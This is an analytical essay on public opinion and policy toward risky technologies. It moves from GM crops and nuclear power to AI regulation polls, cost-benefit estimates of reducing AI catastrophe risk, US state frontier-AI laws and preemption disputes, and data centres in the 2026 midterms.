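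Genetically modified crops in Europe fit this argument well. Scientists insert genes into these plants, for example to make them resist insects or survive weedkiller. The first large American harvests reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably killed people who ate beef. Europeans had little reason to trust official assurances about food. Genetic engineering also scores very high on Slovic's scale of unfamiliarity. By 1999 several EU governments were blocking all new approvals, which they continued to do until 2004. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and most have banned it in at least part of their territory. Farmers in the EU grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain.

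Scientific academies have generally found approved modified crops no riskier to eat than conventional ones, so Europeans may have given up higher yields for little gain in safety. Few of them could notice the loss, because most European farmers had never planted the crops and so lost nothing they were used to, and shoppers could not see that food might have been slightly cheaper. In the United States, farmers adopted the seeds within a few years and would have fought a ban.

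Europe was much more lenient where its own farmers depended on the technology. Its livestock industry relies on imported soybeans for feed, most of them genetically modified, and the EU still lets in millions of tonnes every year. The same governments restricted growing the crop, which was new, but tolerated its established use as feed.

Nuclear power is a less clear example, because it already supplied almost 30% of German electricity in 2000. Germany ruled out new reactors quickly but took more than two decades to close the existing ones. France, where the share was about 75%, passed a law in 2015 to reduce it to 50% by 2025, but declared the target unrealistic two years later, according to Clean Energy Wire. CFCs are harder to reconcile with the argument, because they were used everywhere, yet rich countries gave them up within a decade once substitutes arrived. How entrenched a technology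 is therefore seems to depend less on its age than on the cost of replacing it.

### Support recovers, up to a point

In a March 2026 survey of 1,944 Germans by the polling firm YouGov and the Sinus Institute, 53% thought closing the last reactors had been wrong and 40% thought it right, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Kernkraft* (2026) reports. But only 39% wanted nuclear power in Germany's future energy mix, compared with 62% for solar and 60% for wind, according to Shorouk News' *استطلاع*. Many Germans who regret the closures evidently do not want to reverse them.

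Public opinion had turned by mid-2022, when gas was scarce, prices were rising fast and polls showed a majority for keeping the reactors open. More recently, politicians and experts have proposed using nuclear power again. The far-right AfD introduced a motion in March 2026 to restart reactors, which older anti-nuclear campaigners firmly oppose, according to CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026). In June a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers told the government that a restart was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). In November an expert council of the think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power, as Euronews' *Niemcy. Więcej energii jądrowej i zwrot w polityce klimatycznej* (2026) reports.

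Support for nuclear power has also recovered outside Germany. Belgium repealed its own phase-out law in 2025. That year the Pew Research Center found that 59% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020.

CNA attributes the renewed German debate to worries about energy security and industrial competitiveness. Climate concern probably explains less of it. The share of Germans who named climate change as one of the country's two most pressing problems fell from over 59% in 2021 to about 32% in 2025, while 37% named the economy, according to a survey in Wehrmann (2026), *Fewer people in Germany ready to accept economic losses to save climate*. Governments elsewhere also want more electricity for AI data centres.

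Germans also fear nuclear accidents less than they once did. In the 2026 poll, 52% said they worried little about a serious nuclear accident in Europe and another 18% said they did not worry at all. No accident on the scale of Fukushima has happened for 15 years, and a generation of voters has no memory of Chernobyl. The energy crisis also gave the phase-out a visible cost, and one expensive winter changed opinion more than a decade of deaths from coal smoke had. Yet the loss of Russian gas caused most of the rise in bills, and the reactors could have replaced only a little of that gas because Germany burns most of its gas for heating and industry.

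## Public opinion on AI: the polls and a seven-country experiment

AI seems as new and as hard to understand as nuclear power once did, and most people want governments to control it. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

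Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May. Of these, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% very urgent. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said too much.

The exact figures depend on the wording, as the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows. The institute, which advocates AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory safety standards. The alternative to mandatory standards was extreme, with no regulation and users responsible for any illegal activity, and only 8% chose it. As many as 86% agreed that the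 most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but few people would object to an off switch that costs nothing.

The institute recruited its respondents from online panels that people choose to join, which makes its percentages less reliable than those from random samples. But Fox News drew its sample at random from a national voter file and found majorities of a similar size.

Americans have become somewhat more wary of AI. In January 2025 the institute found that 50% were concerned about AI's growth and 25% were excited, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. By June 2026 the figures were 56% and 18%. Between the two surveys, support for banning more powerful systems rose from 48% to 63% when the only alternative was no regulation. Wording may explain part of that rise, since the later survey described the ban as lasting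 only until research proved such systems safe. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* cites an earlier Monmouth University poll in which 55% thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015.

AI has not yet divided American voters by party the way carbon pricing divided Canadians. In the June survey, Democrats and Republicans were within six points of each other on the main safety questions. They differed more in the AP-NORC poll, where about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and in another Fox News poll 63% of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate it properly. Similar distrust may have contributed to French hostility to the carbon tax.

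### Safety against growth and China

American politicians who oppose strict AI rules often argue that such rules would let China overtake the United States. Pollsters have therefore asked people to choose between safety and a competing aim. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll from December 2025. The table compares their results with those from two of the 2026 polls.

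| Poll | Rival aim | Chose safety | Chose rival aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer safety rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Promoting innovation (against protecting the public) | 80% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Focusing on AI's opportunities (against safety review) | 69% | 19% |

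The polling company Change Research put the choice about China more bluntly to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. More Republicans agreed than disagreed. But in the company's March 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep that lead and slow China down, so voters did care about the lead they might give up.

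These majorities are impressive, but respondents may not have had to sacrifice much. Gallup asked them to accept slower AI development, which is a benefit to the 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast. None of the choices in the table mentioned economic growth, and support would probably be lower if people had to give up some of it. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll called growing the economy highly important, whereas only about half said so of innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China.

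### Three features, no price

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people in seven countries weigh safety against innovation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, as Bechtel and Scheve had done for climate treaties. Each respondent compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

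The proposals varied in three features. Each aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, and the rules would apply either nationally or internationally. A respondent might have to choose, for example, between a national safety rule written by a government and an international innovation rule written by companies.

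Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were about a quarter as large. When respondents rated each proposal from 1 to 7, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint, so most people seem to want some regulation whatever its form.

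The 12-point gap understates how often people preferred safety when they had to choose between it and innovation. Proposals in such an experiment are chosen half the time on average, so a 12-point gap means that people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. But in roughly 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which pulls both figures toward 50%. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

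That is still far from the 80% to 19% in the Fox News poll. Some of the difference comes from the design, since respondents also had to weigh who would write the rules and where they would apply, and Lundgren and Tallberg's main results include people who failed an attention check. The balanced introductions may also have mattered, because choosing between "protecting the public" and "promoting innovation" is easier when the question doesn't mention what innovation might bring.

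Preferences also differed between countries. Safety's lead was largest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, somewhat smaller in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although Chinese respondents were among the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation. They may want the state to direct AI's development more than they want it to limit the risks. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India place more weight on technology-driven growth.

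Respondents in the two countries with the most advanced AI industries were the least keen on international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in the other five countries favoured international rules. A Fox News poll in May 2026 also found American voters split, with 51% for coordinating with other countries and 49% for acting independently. An AI treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol would need the support of both China and the United States.

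Political ideology made little difference to these choices. People cared more about safety if they saw AI as risky and unpredictable and expected it to affect them personally. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with nuclear power, where a single accident can change opinion quickly. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety, which may matter because such people tend to have more political influence.

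Unlike the climate treaties in Bechtel and Scheve's study, the proposals in the experiment had no stated cost. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents knew only that a safety proposal would not aim at innovation, so they could not tell whether this meant a slightly worse chatbot or several years of lost economic growth.

### Jobs and children before extinction

People can also want a rule without doing anything to get it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, even though many of them worried about it.

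The researchers, from the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, wanted to know which warnings would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction.

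Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. Respondents have to choose between messages, whereas many people give high marks to everything if they score each message out of ten. A message scores well if respondents often pick it as the most compelling in its set and rarely as the least.

Jobs was the highest-scoring theme on average, followed by children. Extinction scored lowest. It ranked worst or second-worst for most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The jobs result fits a CBS News (2026) poll from May, in which 65% of 2,064 adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But focus group participants rarely saw their own job as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The three messages about children scored more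 consistently, and both parents and non-parents responded to them.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction scored low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and take more interest in dangers they can relate to their own lives. The experiment didn't test these explanations. It also measured what people said would move them rather than what they did. And we can't tell from a ranking whether even the best message would have persuaded many people to contact a politician.

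The results may also be out of date. By September 2026, about as many Americans told AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control as said it should protect workers. But respondents could call both aims important, so the poll doesn't show which they would choose if they could pick only one.

Campaigners who want to raise AI's salience therefore have reason to talk about jobs and children, even if they worry most about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this and argue that it would create political demand for rules on AI risks in general. But a law on chatbots for teenagers or retraining for workers would do little to stop a developer from releasing a system it could not control. Wilson warned about this kind of remedy, which is chosen to suit the campaign.

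### What happens when the bill arrives

No published survey appears to have asked about AI rules while stating a tax, a price rise or an amount of lost growth. One survey that came close, by the AI Policy Institute (2025), asked about a ban on exporting powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries. It told respondents that critics thought such a ban could increase the cost of AI, among other drawbacks, but gave no amount. Transformer reports that 63% supported the ban. In a University of Maryland survey that presented arguments on both sides, 74% favoured making companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions. The main counterargument was government overreach, not cost.

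*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) put a price on other features of AI. Respondents chose between hypothetical subscriptions that varied in monthly price and in how private conversations were handled. Each extra dollar a month lowered the chance that someone would choose a plan by about one percentage point. If a feature such as letting staff read conversations lowered that chance by five points, avoiding it would be worth about $5 a month. A survey could price a safety test in the same way, by varying how much the test added to a subscription or a tax bill.

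The lack of such surveys matters because majority support for a costly programme can disappear once people are told the cost. PsyPost's *Americans support economic redistribution when the wealthy pay* describes an American study in which most respondents supported public pre-kindergarten programmes when no cost was mentioned. Support fell by nearly 30 percentage points when the proposal included a tax increase at all income levels. An equal fall would reduce the support for AI oversight found by the AI Policy Institute from 59–78%, depending on the wording, to about 29–48%, short of a majority under any wording.

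That comparison is probably too pessimistic. Public nursery education needs tax money, whereas most proposed AI rules would impose their costs on a few developers first. Customers might pay slightly more or wait longer for new products, but few would connect this with a law. The cost would be harder to notice than a tax, as it was when manufacturers replaced CFCs. An opposing campaign could still draw attention to it, and we can't tell from surveys that never mention a cost how many people would still support the rules.

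### What would it be rational to pay?

Economists can estimate what a reduction in risk is worth without asking people about AI. US agencies assessing safety rules value each prevented death at around $10 million, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life. They base it mainly on the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose workers will accept $1,000 a year less for a job with a one-in-10,000 lower risk of death each year. Then 10,000 such workers together give up $10 million to prevent one expected death.

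Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, applied the $10 million figure to the risk of human extinction from AI. If that risk is 1%, removing it is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP. Jones considers 1% a fairly cautious assumption, because the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

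The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, not what it would make sense to spend on measures that may not work. Jones therefore built a model with further assumptions. In his main case, the danger comes once, after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. If a country spends *s* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

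0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^*s*

People in Jones's model care only about their own lives, not future generations. He calculates that they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different values for the main assumptions, the average was 8.1%.

In a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In Jones's main case, spending nothing would also be best if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

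However, Jones's January 2025 draft appears to overstate how much spending his assumptions justify. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. Under the formula above, it would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The error seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of income but spending in decades of income, which understates the cost tenfold.

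With the mismatch corrected, the main case would justify no spending, because even the first dollar, which does the most good, would bring only about 40 cents of benefit. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the risk were 5%, as many researchers think, the first dollar would bring about $2. Spending would also be worthwhile if each dollar removed two and a half times as much risk as Jones assumes. The mismatch does not affect the $100,000 figure, but we cannot use that figure to decide how much to spend without knowing how well the available measures work.

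### Prevention for the people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures instead of a share of GDP. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Their list includes vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, a network for monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole programme to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

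A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people worldwide. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, which gives $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. At a high interest rate of 7%, the benefit is still worth $646 billion today, well above the cost.

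About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. Philosophers known as longtermists, by contrast, often defend such spending by pointing to the huge number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government could not act on that argument. If preventing extinction mattered overwhelmingly more than anything else, the government ought to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove any government that tried. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify far less spending, because it is based on what people are willing to pay for their own safety.

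The weakest step is the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is 0.5 points, and on their cautious assumptions the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points. The case for the AI measures is also less certain than the case for the programme as a whole. They account for at most about $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest pays for protection against pandemics, where governments know much better what to buy.

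Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make a policy popular. A worker who accepts lower wages for a safer job gets all the extra safety herself, but when she pays a tax to prevent a catastrophe, she is almost as well protected as if she hadn't paid. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters gave politicians no detectable credit for flood defences that returned many times their cost.

Spending $400 billion over ten years would cost each American about $120 a year, including about $3 for AI. These sums are small enough to put to voters. But the $3 covers only research and policy design, not the medicines, products and income that people might go without if strict rules delayed useful AI.

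## State laws on frontier AI: from California's vetoed bill to mandatory audits

State legislators who want safer AI have tried to make developers pay for it, rather than asking voters for even the few dollars a year that Shulman and Thornley's AI measures would cost. Their bills concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a milder one since.

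### What SB 1047 would have cost developers

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that it also covered modified versions of such models if the modification cost at least $10 million. The bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its headquarters.

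Several of the duties mainly required staff and paperwork. A developer had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check who their customers were, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

California's vetoed bill, *SB 1047*, would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. If a new model would earn its developer $4 billion in its first year, delaying its release by three months to make it safer would cost about $1 billion in sales, much more than any auditor would charge.

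If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, that meant up to $100 million for the first violation and up to $300 million for later ones.

### The fight over the bill

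Local News Matters reports that Meta wrote to legislators that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and that Google wrote that it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop and deploy AI. More than 130 startup founders and the startup investor Y Combinator warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against it. The trade group Chamber of Progress said the bill rested on "science fiction fantasies", according to Pluribus News.

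AI developers were split over California's SB 1047. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill and Elon Musk's company xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Anthropic became more favorable to it after legislators dropped a planned regulatory agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Its chief executive then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that every major AI company either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a trade group that did, though members don't always share their group's position. The campaign for the bill came mainly from small advocacy groups, with help from some Hollywood actors.

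Nobody has a reliable figure for what opponents spent. California's disclosure reports list the bills that a company lobbied on but don't divide the money between them. Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, compared with its previous quarterly record of $1.3 million, but CalMatters (2024) links the increase to a different bill, which would have made technology companies pay news outlets.

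Polls on SB 1047 produced opposite results depending on who paid for them. In late August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favoured the bill, found 70% of Californians for it and 13% against. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% for and 46% against. The chamber told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave and take jobs with them. The claim about startups was misleading, since few small startups could spend $100 million training a model. Still, the result suggests that opponents could have turned many voters against the bill by describing its costs this way. They didn't need to, because the decision was Governor Gavin Newsom's.

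### Newsom's reasons

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to the bill's scope. He thought covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for putting strict requirements on even basic functions, whether or not a model was used for anything risky. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

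Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is hard to reconcile with his objection that SB 1047 ignored small models, which applies at least as strongly to SB 53. The important difference between the bills was what they required of the covered companies.

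Some of Newsom's other reasons hold up better. After the veto, he asked a group of academics to study the question, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, which became the basis of SB 53. A duty to publish information also burdens harmless uses less than a duty to prevent harm does. But Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation, so the lobbying had at least addressed something he cared about.

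### Three laws that passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Assemblyman Alex Bores, in June 2025. That version would have prohibited the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, and she signed the rewritten version in March 2026.

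The rewrite of the RAISE Act removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Hochul said the changes were needed because the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also points to pressure from the technology industry.

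Illinois passed its version, SB 315, in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

| | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million a year | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
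| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
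| Main duties begin | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

All three laws let developers decide what their safety plans contain. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standard and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Negotiators in Montreal could require a 50% cut in CFCs because there was an agreed way to measure it. AI has no equivalent number because researchers don't agree on how to show that a model is safe.

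Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements, including its own plan, which limits what the audit can achieve. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, said in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that a company could follow its plan and still release something dangerous. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids them from holding a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has some reason to be lenient.

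TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected, fairly, that without national standards auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Legislators kept the audits but delayed the bill's start date from 2027 to 2028.

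### What it costs to comply

No government or independent researcher appears to have published an estimate of what developers will spend to comply with these laws. Judging by the duties the laws impose, it will probably not be much. Companies need staff to write the plans and reports, lawyers to check them and, in Illinois, an auditor. New York and Illinois also make the covered companies share the cost of administering the law.

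Suppose all this costs a developer $10 million a year, enough to employ 20 people at $300,000 each and pay $4 million for audits and fees. That would be 2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. It would be less than 0.1% for OpenAI, which had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, and about 0.003% for Google's parent, Alphabet, which had $350 billion in 2024. The true cost could be several times higher and still be less than 1% of revenue for either of these two companies.

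The extra cost may be smaller still, because the largest developers were already doing much of the work. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators wrote that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all disclosed enough. The penalties also would not deter a large company that preferred to ignore the law, since the maximum is $3 million, which OpenAI would bring in about every two hours at its 2025 revenue.

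### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 315 in 2026. The obvious explanation is that the later bill demanded less of the company. It had no release ban, its possible fines were smaller, and its duties resembled what OpenAI already did. Such a law can even help a company in that position because most of the new work falls on rivals that disclosed less, as Leone observed of regulation in general.

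Supporters of the laws point instead to growing evidence of danger. Didech cited an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company considered too capable at hacking to release publicly. After the House vote, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that enforceable accountability mattered more as models grew more powerful.

The two explanations are compatible, but the falling cost seems to account for more of OpenAI's change. If new evidence had been the main cause, one might expect the company to ask for stronger rules than those it fought in 2024, such as a ban on releasing dangerous models, but SB 315 is much weaker. The audits are the best evidence for the other explanation, because they added a new cost and OpenAI could have joined TechNet in opposing them. Low costs are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's support, because it had also backed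 the final version of SB 1047, which included both the ban and the audits.

OpenAI also wanted the same rules everywhere. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was best placed to regulate frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel". Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. For a national company, one mild standard in several large states is better than a different law in each. DuPont had a similar motive for backing an international limit on CFCs.

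### Attempts to override the states

Many technology companies would have preferred no state laws. Congress can override state law by passing a statute, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the same bill that cut the clean energy credits. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republican governors were among those who had objected to it.

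President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that some state AI laws were already invalid because they conflicted with federal regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, believes that neither the president nor the commission has the power to invalidate state AI laws.

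None of these steps has repealed a frontier AI law, but federal pressure has probably kept one from passing. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia still defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary that June, with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

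Congress returned to the question in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the override. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the main duties in the three state laws.

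After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed a new version of the bill on the 19th that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to this, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill.

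The argument continued at a panel in Washington on December 1. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia objected to any three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, head of the trade group the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied that inconsistent state rules were especially expensive for small businesses. The three frontier laws put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though his point may be true of state AI laws in general.

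### Putting a number on lost innovation

Schruers's association has published the only large cost figure in this debate. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, including rules for employers and chatbots, and relies on the association's own assumptions about how much those laws slow adoption. It is therefore of almost no use for estimating the cost of safety plans and audits for a few developers.

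Spread over 130 million households, $600 billion would be roughly $460 a year each. Many voters would be angry to see that on a bill, but no bill would show it. A Canadian driver could work out what the carbon charge cost her from the litres she bought, whereas nobody can look up the price of an AI product that a company would have released sooner under different laws. Companies with an obvious interest in saying so tell voters only that innovation will suffer, and voters can't easily tell whether it is true.

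Politicians may take companies' threats to leave more seriously, because they would notice if a large employer left. This could help explain why Newsom rejected the first bill and why Illinois, where none of the leading developers has its headquarters, was the first state to require audits. But the threat is weaker than it sounds, because the New York law applies to models that are developed, deployed or operating in the state. A company that moved its offices to Texas would still have to comply unless it also gave up its New York customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all kept their headquarters in California since SB 53 took effect, but that law costs them so little that it was unlikely to drive them out.

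## Data centres and the 2026 US midterm elections

Voters can see a data centre being built down the road, whereas they can't look up the price of an AI product that never appeared. AI companies need many of these warehouse-sized buildings full of computers to train and run their models. The visible burden comes from the technology itself, rather than from the remedy as it did with carbon taxes, and in 2026 it made AI a campaign issue. On 3 November, halfway through Donald Trump's term, Americans elected the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. In dozens of towns and counties, they also voted directly on data centres.

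### What a data centre costs its neighbours

A data centre that draws 25 megawatts around the clock uses about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes. The largest planned sites would draw hundreds of times as much power. In August OpenAI said it had secured 8,000 megawatts at one campus in Ohio, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*.

A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills or lower them. Suppose a region's power system costs $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 10 cents each. Data centres then buy another 2 billion. If the existing plants and lines can meet the extra demand and the extra fuel costs $100 million a year, the average falls to 9.2 cents, because more buyers share the fixed costs. If the utility has to spend an extra $400 million a year on fuel, new plants and new lines, the average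 rises to 11.7 cents. Households then pay more unless regulators charge the difference to the data centres.

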